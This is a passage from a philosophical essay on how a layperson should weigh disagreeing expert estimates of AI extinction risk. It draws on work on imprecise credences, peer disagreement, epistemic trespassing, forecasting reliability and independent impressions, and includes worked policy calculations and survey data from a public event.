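She could also hold an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities instead of a single one. With a range of 1% to 50%, she would reject any figure outside those limits but favour none inside them. Elga (2010) argues against such ranges in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, but first gives an example that makes them attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary.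 Defenders of imprecise credence say that a cleverer person with the same evidence would have no better reason to name a number.

Finally, she could refuse to give any number, even a range, because she thinks the question has no useful numerical answer.

A credence of 50% is a definite opinion, so it does not express any of these. Elga points out that we have very little evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but our credence should clearly be close to 50%, because neither answer is more likely than the other. The layperson has no such reason to think that extinction and survival are equally likely. If she said 50%, she would be agreeing with Researcher C and disagreeing with A and B.

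She also can't use 50% every time she suspends judgment. If she did so for extinction, survival without control of AI and survival with control of it, the total would be 150%. Someone with a credence of 50% in a claim will normally neither believe nor disbelieve it, but a person can do neither without having that credence. Chandler notes in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that models with a single probability handle agnosticism badly, and that this has made imprecise models more popular.

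### Feldman's argument from disagreement

Richard Feldman taught a course on religion to students who disagreed about whether God exists but considered one another's beliefs reasonable. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, he argues that their beliefs couldn't all have been reasonable. His argument concerns epistemic peers, people who are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning ability and background information, and who have fully discussed their evidence.

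Feldman imagines a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did. Only one of them can be guilty, so the evidence against each man is evidence that the other is innocent. The detective should therefore suspend judgment rather than pick a suspect and believe he is guilty, regardless of which evidence she found first. Feldman's general lesson is the Uniqueness Thesis, the view that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to a claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment.

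Peers may each have evidence they can't put into words, such as a strong feeling that the arguments favour their side. Feldman thinks this doesn't justify either of them in keeping their belief. Suppose two people with equally good eyesight look out of the same window, and one sees the dean in the courtyard while the other sees nobody. Once they have told each other what they saw, neither can reasonably assume that the other's eyes are at fault, so both should suspend judgment.

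The layperson is in much the same position as the detective, with two conflicting reports, although she is not a peer of A or C. Feldman says that if the evidence identifies the real experts, everyone should agree with them, and if it doesn't, nobody has a basis for preferring either view. The layperson tried to choose between A and C by their credentials, interests and track records, but these didn't identify the real expert, so by Feldman's reasoning she has no basis for preferring either view.

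The three researchers disagree about claims such as "the evidence supports a probability above 5%", which B and C accept and A rejects. She should suspend judgment about these claims, rather than about the claim that extinction will happen, which none of the three believes. If she suspends judgment about every such claim with a threshold between 1% and 50%, she ends up with the imprecise credence.

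One objection is that peers may start from different assumptions. Holley (2013), in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality*, accuses Feldman of treating such cases like ordinary disputes about evidence. AI risk may be such a case, since the worried and sceptical forecasters who spent weeks in discussion in 2023 still disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Feldman answers that once people know about each other's starting points, they need a reason to prefer their own. Even if Holley is right, his objection helps the researchers more than the layperson. A and C may be entitled to keep assumptions that have guided their work for years, but she has no such assumptions, or at least none that have survived years of expert scrutiny.

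Feldman doesn't think every disagreement calls for suspending judgment. Nobody has to suspend judgment about astrology just because some intelligent people believe in it. He finds it difficult to say exactly how such cases differ from the cases that do call for it, but suggests that in those the evidence was modest to begin with. Forecasts of human extinction also rest on modest evidence.

### Whether the experts have knowledge or only opinions

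When experts contradict each other, at most one side has knowledge, because incompatible claims can't both be true. A layperson can't tell which side, if either, has it. Fileva concludes in *What Do Experts Know?* that laypeople should assume, for practical purposes, that all the experts have expert opinion at best.

Fileva calls it "a grave error" to conclude that experts who disagree aren't worth listening to. Doctors may disagree about a treatment, but none of them will recommend an astrologer, and following any of them is usually better than deciding alone. She also defends a woman who kept consulting doctors until she found one she agreed with. If the doctors' opinions carry equal weight and no evidence favors one over another, preferring one option may be a good enough reason to choose it.

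This is sensible advice about what to do, because the woman had to choose a treatment or go without one, but it is much less convincing as advice about what to believe. A layperson who adopted A's 1% because she liked it would be nearly certain that humanity will survive, without any evidence that A is more reliable than C. The experts' opinions also rule out far less here, since they allow any probability from 1% to 50%.

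Fileva also thinks that debates that go on for years without specialists changing sides may ultimately be clashes between intuitions that lie outside anyone's expertise. If so, a layperson should see each position as a mixture of expert knowledge and ordinary intuition. This seems a fair description of A and C, who know the same experiments and arguments and still disagree by a factor of 50. The layperson can accept what they tell her about how AI systems behave, and treat the final percentage as partly a matter of temperament.

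### How preemption and the total-evidence view lead to suspension

Preemptionists can conclude that the layperson should suspend judgment. Because A and C disagree, no authority's estimate can replace hers, and she still can't rely on her own reasons. She can base her credence only on the limits that all three researchers accept, so her range is 1% to 50%.

On the total-evidence view, she suspends judgment only if her evidence is balanced or too unspecific to support a number. Balance alone isn't enough, because balanced evidence can still support a precise number. If everyone had started at 10%, for example, the researchers' estimates would nearly cancel out and the Bayesian method would give her a precise 8%. She needs an imprecise credence because she doesn't know where everyone started. Different starting points gave results from 0.1% to 92%, and if she can't rule any of them out, her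 range should be at least that wide.

The two kinds of suspension also respond differently to new arguments. If she thinks of another reason why the off switch will work, it changes nothing under preemption. On the total-evidence view, it should lower her range somewhat, although a range that wide will still contain most of the same figures.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Experts' estimates of the risk might not deserve much trust even if the experts agreed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI. They republished the essay in 2026, saying that newer estimates were no more rigorous.

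A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of cases a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

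A forecaster can also use a model. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event, whereas the risk from AI depends on inventions and political decisions, which nobody has a tested model of.

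Only the forecaster's own judgment remains. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

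Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's ordinary record, which people often treat as a reason to trust their judgment, is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first would score higher. This is because their forecasts differ only for events with a probability below 1%, where the difference hardly affects their scores.

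These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each differently. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Skill at forecasting rare events can therefore be measured in principle. The more serious problem is that someone who is good at forecasting rare floods may have no special ability to forecast what AI will do.

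Forecasters are trying to get around this by predicting smaller disasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chance of harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. People will be able to check the predictions about smaller harms, and if those turn out to be accurate, that will be some reason to take the 5% figure seriously. However, a disaster that kills a thousand people may have quite different causes from one that kills everyone.

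Geoffrey Hinton seems to agree with much of the criticism. He told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable and that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. International Business Times reports that he had earlier told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". His remarks are consistent if he means only that the evidence doesn't rule out 10%. He might also accept 5% or 20% as reasonable, in which case his view is closer to an imprecise credence than to a precise one of 10%.

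### Whether decisions imply probabilities anyway

Forecasters reply that people can decline to state a probability but can't avoid acting on one. A government that spends nothing on preventing extinction is treating the risk as too small to be worth the money. Officials who call the risk "negligible" are also making an estimate, but a vaguer one than a percentage.

Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to adopt policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". A government that adopted only such policies would make the same choices as one that was sure the risk was negligible. They also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is a forecast about extinction by AI, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they criticize. A reader of their essay asked whether, given the uncertainty,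 policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof. They argue that in a liberal democracy, a state has to justify limiting people's freedom, and it can't do that with guesses that reasonable people may reject. This principle is about the use of power, and one can accept it without thinking that the risk is low. It also has less force for a layperson who is only deciding what to believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object to forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private decision-makers.

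The forecasters' reply proves less than it seems to, because a single decision reveals only whether someone's credence is above or below a certain level. A person can often be confident of that without having a precise credence. A risk analyst quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus therefore recommends first working out how high the risk would have to be to justify a policy, then asking whether it is that high.

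### Two policies

Suppose that extinction would be a loss of 100 units, and that a policy would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the policy's expected benefit is 0.1 × *p* × 100, or 10*p*. The policy is worth adopting if 10*p* is greater than its cost, that is, if *p* is greater than the cost divided by 10.

A policy that costs 0.05 units is therefore worth adopting if the risk is above 0.5%, and one that costs 1.5 units is worth adopting if the risk is above 15%. The table shows the expected benefit minus the cost in each case.

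| Source of the estimate | Probability | Cheap policy | Expensive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 1% | +0.05 | −1.4 |
| Researcher B | 10% | +0.95 | −0.5 |
| Researcher C | 50% | +4.95 | +3.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 20.3% | +1.98 | +0.53 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% | +0.89 | −0.56 |

All three researchers should favour the cheap policy, so the layperson can support it without deciding which of them is right. They are divided over the expensive policy, and a layperson who pooled their estimates would support or oppose it depending on which of the two averages she used.

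Suspending judgment only in the juror's sense doesn't by itself tell her what to do about either policy. Feldman points out that people can act while suspending judgment, as when two travellers reach a fork that isn't on their map and each picks a road. Unlike the travellers, who have no reason to prefer either road, the layperson has a reason to prefer the cheap policy to doing nothing, but she can see it only if she is willing to say that the risk is above 0.5%. If she refuses to make any numerical judgment, she loses the one clear recommendation that the experts' estimates support.

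An imprecise credence of 1% to 50% still supports that recommendation, because every figure in the range is above 0.5%. It doesn't settle whether to adopt the expensive policy, because 15% lies inside the range. New evidence may not settle this either. The news that raised the three researchers' estimates in the earlier example would move her range to 2.9% to 75%, which still includes 15%.

Agreement about the cheap policy is also more fragile than the table suggests. The superforecasters' median estimate in the 2022 tournament was 0.38%, just below the threshold. A policy may also backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to do. If there is a 70% chance that the cheap policy removes a tenth of the risk and a 30% chance that it adds a tenth, the expected reduction is only 4% of the risk. The threshold then rises to 1.25%, and A should oppose the policy.

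The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. Someone who also counts all the people who might live in the future could put the loss at 100,000 units instead of 100. Even the expensive policy would then be worth adopting at any risk above 0.015%, and all three researchers should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this way of thinking to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. Whether or not the comparison is fair, training in computer science doesn't give A, B or C any special knowledge of the value of future lives.

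### Elga's objection to imprecise credences

An imprecise credence does not settle whether the layperson should support or oppose the expensive policy. Elga argues that regarding both options as reasonable leads to irrational choices.

He imagines someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%. She is offered two bets, one right after the other, and knows about both in advance. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. If her credence were a single number, she would take the first bet if it was below 60% and the second if it was above 40%, so she would always take at least one. With the range, each bet looks optional, so a permissive rule would let her refuse both and give up a certain $5.

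The same thing can happen with policies. Suppose a government can buy a new safeguard for 1.5 units and then save 1.6 units by scrapping an old one that is equally effective. Doing both leaves the risk unchanged and saves 0.1 units. Buying the new safeguard makes sense if the risk is above 15%, and scrapping the old one makes sense if it is below 16%. A layperson who puts the risk anywhere from 1% to 50% could consider both steps optional and reject both, even though she would certainly do better by accepting both.

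Elga objects to acting on the midpoint of the range as a remedy. If the evidence is too vague to support a precise credence, he argues, it is also too vague to support the precise choices this rule would dictate. The midpoint also depends on the scale. Halfway between 1% and 50% is 25.5%, which favours the expensive policy, but the midpoint on a log-odds scale is about 9%, which counts against it. Elga also denies that refusing the first bet should narrow the bettor's range, since turning down a bet is not evidence about the weather.

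Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person must handle a series of choices. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains how a reply of this kind can work with a rule called maximin. The person finds each option's lowest expected value across the probabilities in her range, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. On its own, the first bet has a lowest expected value of −$5, so she would refuse it. But she can foresee that if she takes it, she will also take the second to secure the $5. Her choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so she takes both bets.

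Mahtani doesn't accept this defence. She argues that people with imprecise credences will bet in an unstable and unpredictable way, so they can't be sure how they will respond to the second bet. But in the safeguards example, the layperson doesn't need to predict her later choice. Under maximin, buying the new safeguard is better whatever she does about the old one, because it improves the worst case.

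But maximin takes away most of the neutrality that made suspension attractive, because she would always act on the highest estimate in her range, whatever A and B thought. Her worst case is C's estimate, on which the expected loss is 50 units if she does nothing and 46.5 with the expensive policy (45 plus the cost of 1.5), so she should support the policy. She should pay up to 5 units for it, as C would. If a fourth researcher put the risk at 99%, she should pay up to 9.9 units.

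I think Elga's objection shows that the layperson shouldn't make related decisions in isolation, but not that she has evidence for a precise figure. His conclusion is about perfectly rational agents, and he allows that the same evidence may permit several precise credences. So even if he is right, she could adopt 9.4% and oppose the expensive policy, or adopt 20.3% and support it, as long as she used the same figure for every decision that depends on the risk.

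## Setting the experts aside and reasoning for oneself

A layperson who can't choose between the researchers, distrusts their average and finds a range of 1% to 50% too wide to be useful could set the researchers aside and think about the question herself. The case for this is that if A's and C's opinions cancel out, or if neither is an authority on extinction, she has only her own reasons to go on. Her best argument is the one about the off switch, which would take her back to 2%.

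### Whether the experts' disagreement helps her

Preemptionists answer that disagreement among experts doesn't make a layperson any better placed to judge the question. A patient who hears two surgeons disagree about an operation doesn't learn surgery from it. Constantin and Grundmann therefore advise suspending judgment when authorities conflict.

Their answer assumes that the researchers are still better placed than she is, but some people deny that anyone is well placed to forecast extinction. The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Yet she doesn't regard everyone as equally clueless. She compares one group of forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill most of humanity by 2200, with the superforecasters in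 the 2022 tournament, who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

If nobody were an authority, preemption would no longer exclude the off-switch argument, because nobody would have evaluated it better than the layperson has. But she should still give the argument only as much weight as her judgment of such arguments deserves. In the earlier Bayesian example, it lowered her credence in catastrophe from 10% to 2%, which divides her odds by about 5.4. That drop is justified only if she would be about 5.4 times as likely to find such an argument convincing when humanity is safe as when it isn't. Someone who can't assess the technical points is unlikely to be that discriminating. If she would be convinced 80% of the time when humanity is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't, her credence should fall only to 7.7%.

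The off switch is also a poor topic for someone who wants to do without experts. Even if no one is an authority on extinction as a whole, safety researchers know more than she does about this part of it, so the preemptionist's answer still applies. She has more reason to rely on her own views about how voters or governments would respond to a dangerous AI, since A and C have no training in politics either.

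### Huemer's three strategies

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that ordinary people usually shouldn't try to settle public controversies by their own reasoning, although teachers often encourage it. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), he compares three strategies for someone of normal ability who prefers a true belief to no belief, and no belief to a false one. Under "credulity", she finds out what most experts believe and believes it too. Under "skepticism", she suspends judgment straight away. Under "critical thinking", she assesses the arguments without giving any weight to who endorses them.

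When the experts agree, Huemer recommends credulity. A critical thinker who reaches their conclusion has gained nothing, and one who reaches a different conclusion is more likely to be wrong than they are. When the experts disagree, he recommends skepticism. A critical thinker who can't make up her mind could have suspended judgment at the start. If she does reach a view, she shouldn't trust it, because people with more knowledge and more time have failed to agree. This suggests that the typical expert is unreliable on the question, and she has no advantage over them.

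The strength of this argument depends on how reliable she is and how much she minds being wrong. If a true belief is again worth 1 and a false one is worth −*k*, and she is right with probability *r*, forming a belief beats suspending judgment only when *k* is below *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). At 50% the limit is 1, so she should suspend judgment if she minds an error more than she values a truth. At 60% the limit is 1.5. Huemer doesn't prove that she is at 50%, because lay judgment can be worth something even on questions where experts disagree. But she needs some reason to think she does better than chance on such questions, and she has no track record on extinction.

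Huemer also describes a student who tells his professor that he has thought critically about the foundations of ethics and reached a conclusion. The professor wouldn't adopt the conclusion on the student's word. But if the student's method is reliable, his conclusion should be evidence for other people too, and if it isn't, he shouldn't rely on it himself. Similarly, the layperson would hardly accept an estimate of 2% from a stranger with her education who had spent a few evenings thinking about off switches, so she shouldn't trust her own estimate much more if she reached it the same way.

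She might compromise by combining her own estimate with the experts'. Huemer grants that an ideal reasoner would generally benefit from the extra information, but he thinks real people give their own impressions too much weight, and that the possible gain is too small to justify the risk. The three researchers' figures support his view. Their geometric mean of odds corresponds to a probability of 9.4%. Including her own 2% at a tenth of a researcher's weight lowers this only to 9.0%. The result is 6.5% if she counts herself as a fourth researcher, and 4.4% if she gives herself as much weight as all three together.

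Huemer allows two exceptions. People may have to think for themselves about matters that no expert discusses, such as a decision in their private lives. They may also do better than the experts on a question that is easy for anyone who tries, if many of the experts are too biased to try. The risk of AI catastrophe is clearly not an easy question. The experts' bias alone doesn't justify setting them aside, because the layperson may be biased too. A owns shares in an AI company and C depends on worried donors, but the layperson would also prefer not to believe that she and her family may be killed.

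The discussion so far concerns accuracy. In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, and argues that its value lies in forming and using a "critical identity". A citizen may well have reason to become someone who thinks about public questions. That would justify the evenings she spent thinking about the off switch, but not her confidence in the conclusion she reached.

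### Experts outside their own fields

Experts can also be outsiders when they judge questions beyond their own field. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) defines the term as passing judgment in a field where one lacks the evidence or the skills to judge well. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted, against the medical evidence, that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

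Trespassing is hardest to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which people can answer only by combining evidence or skills from several fields. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, a question for geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers. The question of human extinction by AI is at least as mixed, since it involves machine learning, biology, military strategy and politics.

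Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer. The other field may have nothing relevant to contribute, the trespasser's own evidence may already settle the matter, or the trespasser's skills may carry over. He thinks people are rarely entitled to any of them. Research on learning weakens the third excuse, which is the most tempting, because it suggests that skills carry over mainly between similar tasks. In one experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. Evidence for transfer between very different tasks is much weaker, and people sometimes apply skills to problems they don't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

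AI researchers who forecast the end of humanity are open to this criticism. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees with Marcus that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields where they expect the disaster to begin. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* likewise criticizes the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. Researchers who think the risk is low go beyond their expertise just as much. A's estimate of 1% also depends on what governments and armies will do, and a low estimate requires as much knowledge of them as a high one.

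Ballantyne suggests learning the other field, working with people who know it, or giving confident answers only to the part of the question that falls within one's own field. C could therefore say that if someone builds superhuman AI, there is an 80% chance that people will lose control of it. The 70% estimate that everyone would then die falls largely within other fields, so C should either consult people in those fields or call the figure an outsider's guess. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) quotes a similar rule from Mikkel Gerken, that experts who speak outside their field should qualify what they say if listeners might take it for expert testimony.

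In September 2026, 42 mathematicians wrote to the president of the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, to express "extreme concern" about the pace of AI. According to Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying. They are qualified to judge how good AI has become at mathematics, and their evidence doesn't come from AI companies' publicity. But they also think it highly likely that the systems are comparably strong in areas such as cybersecurity and the development of biological agents, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. They may be right, but they have no special authority on those subjects. Their letter is therefore good evidence that AI is progressing rapidly, but much weaker evidence about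 extinction.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to draw the boundaries. His title suggests that a field may occupy a question to which it has no good claim. This worry is serious for extinction, because whether AI researchers or the political scientists who doubt them are trespassing depends on which field owns the question. But on Ballantyne's definition, expertise depends on having enough evidence and skill to answer a question, so a field can't acquire it by claiming the question first. By that test, everyone who gives a confident probability of extinction is probably trespassing, including the layperson who says 2%.

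### What Timothy Gowers learned from reading

Ballantyne criticizes confident opinions on questions beyond one's competence, but he thinks people may properly investigate such questions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is an example. In 2026 he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist who had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be (Gowers 2026).

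Until then he had worried about climate change far more than AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone.

He doubted himself because many very intelligent people disagreed with him and he knew he had thought much less about AI than about climate change. He also admits he had avoided the subject because he feared what it might require of him. If he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, could he look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk? A reader with that fear has a motive to find reassuring arguments convincing.

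At a conference dinner, a colleague gave Gowers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He read it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He describes a controversy as a stack of layers. The bottom layer holds the arguments that occur to people when they first think about an issue, the next holds the usual rejoinders, and the one above that holds the replies to those rejoinders. He realized that nearly all his own arguments had come from the bottom layer. But he says at the outset that he won't try to persuade anyone of a particular position, because he is far too uncertain.

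In his account, a layperson might use her own reasoning to reach a verdict on the risk, to find out which arguments already have answers, or to judge the people who are arguing. Huemer's objections apply mainly to reaching a verdict, which Gowers declines to do.

It takes much less skill to find out which arguments have replies. Yudkowsky and Soares give the standard reply to Gowers's point about wants, which is that whether a chess program "wants" to win is a question about words, since it will beat its opponent either way. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* responds that the question isn't only about words, because whether an AI really wants things affects what one should predict about it. A layperson can follow this exchange without knowing who is right, and she will then know that the claim "machines have no desires" has been disputed.

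The same correction applies to the off-switch argument, because instrumental convergence is a well-known objection to it. If she can't answer the objection, she should give her argument less weight and move from 2% back towards the 10% she started from. She would have reason to go above 10% only if she also took the objection to show that AI is dangerous, and she isn't equipped to judge that.

A layperson who knows the arguments can also judge the disputants better, because she can see who answers the other side's points. The psychologist Steven Pinker, an outsider to AI, argues that people worried about AI wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep increasing. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* by citing a study in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test. He adds that Pinker guessed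 in 2022 that larger models would still fail at tasks such as adding one trophy to two. The layperson can easily check that later models succeed at them.

Huemer makes a similar argument for the other side on his blog, Fake Nous. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* begins with AI researchers' history of exaggerated predictions, including one from 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Both records concern only the speed of progress, and they point in opposite directions, so a layperson who had read only Huemer or only Alexander would see half the evidence.

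### An audience at Harvard

A public event at Harvard on March 11, 2026 gives some idea of how laypeople respond to the arguments. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

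About 180 people attended. Before and after the event, they could answer the adapted AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment in an anonymous survey, choosing from seven probability ranges. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

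| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | Respondents | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person, who had heard nothing about the subject, also gave a higher answer afterwards. The ten "experts" chose that label themselves, and only two changed their answers, so the last row is very weak evidence about experts.

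The shift is unlikely to be chance. If people who changed their minds had been equally likely to move up or down, a split as lopsided as 29 to 6 would be very rare. This suggests that the event changed people's answers, but it doesn't show whether the new answers were more accurate. Self-selection is also a problem, and about half of the audience isn't in the matched sample. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous.

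The study also had no comparison event. If an equally skilled sceptic had spoken for an hour and lowered newcomers' estimates by 12 points, the results would have reflected the choice of speaker. A layperson can guard against this by asking herself, before she attends such a talk, what credence she expects to hold afterwards. By the rules of probability, her present credence should equal the average of the credences she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. If she is at 50% and expects to leave at 62% whatever the quality of the arguments, she should either move to 62% now or plan to discount the speaker's effect on her.

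The pattern in the table fits Gowers's layers. Newcomers were hearing some of the rejoinders for the first time, while people who knew the subject well had already taken them into account. The worried and sceptical forecasters who debated for weeks in 2023 also knew a good deal beforehand, and they barely changed their estimates. So newcomers may have changed theirs partly because they were catching up on known arguments, which is a gain even if their final percentages deserve little trust.

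The newcomers' confidence is more troubling. It rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale among those who had known only a little, compared with an average rise of 0.3. They had spent about an hour on a question that experts have failed to settle in years. Ballantyne warns that people who lack knowledge of a subject often don't know enough to notice. After Katja Grace gave a talk called *Will AI end everything?*, the most common reaction was that it helped people feel they could think about the question themselves instead of deferring. She welcomed this but joked that they might be like people looking at modern art and thinking their five-year-old could do it.

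### Independent impressions

People who think for themselves can mislead others if nobody knows which of their opinions are their own. Some writers on forecasting and reasoning therefore distinguish two kinds of belief. EA Forum's *Independent impression* defines an independent impression as what someone would believe without deferring to anyone. An all-things-considered belief also takes account of what other people think. The layperson's independent impression is 2%, or somewhat higher now that she has encountered the objection to her argument. Her all-things-considered belief depends on how much weight she gives A, B and C.

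In a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, a reader complained that there was no accepted name for people's opinions before they factor in the opinions of others, and Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". Gregory Lewis later drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". People who use the distinction try to say which of the two they are reporting, and usually base their decisions on their all-things-considered credence.

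The labels are meant to stop others from counting the same opinion more than once. Suppose ten friends have read only Researcher C and adopt C's estimate of 50% out of deference. Someone who averages their answers with those of A, B and C gets 43%, because eleven of the thirteen figures come from C. If the friends say they are deferring, that person can leave them out and get 20.3%. Surveys could ask experts to label their answers too. The AI Impacts question doesn't specify which kind of belief to report, so nobody can tell how many respondents gave 10% because they had heard that figure from others.

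Labels also preserve information that deference would hide. Suppose 101 people have separate evidence on a yes/no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they all report their independent impressions, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they instead answer in turn, each taking account of earlier answers, the group does worse. Once the first two agree, a third person with contrary evidence is outnumbered and goes along with them, as does everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two are in the same position. The group therefore follows the first pair to agree, and that pair is right only 69% of the time (0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16)).

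This benefit depends on people being right more often than not. If each person had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of independent impressions would be wrong about 98% of the time. Nobody knows whether laypeople are right more often than not about extinction, so someone who pools opinions may reasonably give theirs little or no weight, but she can do this only if she knows which opinions come from laypeople.

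Both accounts of deference allow the practice, since even a preemptionist can keep an independent impression in mind and report it. The layperson can therefore keep thinking about the off switch and discussing it with others without having to pretend that her conclusion is as good as a researcher's.

The boundary between the two beliefs is not always clear. Robin Hanson, according to EA Forum, asked how to classify something that a person looked up in an encyclopedia, or vaguely remembers looking up long ago. Laypeople learned much of what they know about AI this way. An independent impression also excludes deference to other people's beliefs but can still be influenced by their arguments. The 89 people at Harvard could all have left with honest independent impressions, but they had listened to the same speaker, so anyone pooling their answers should count them as far fewer than 89 separate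 opinions.
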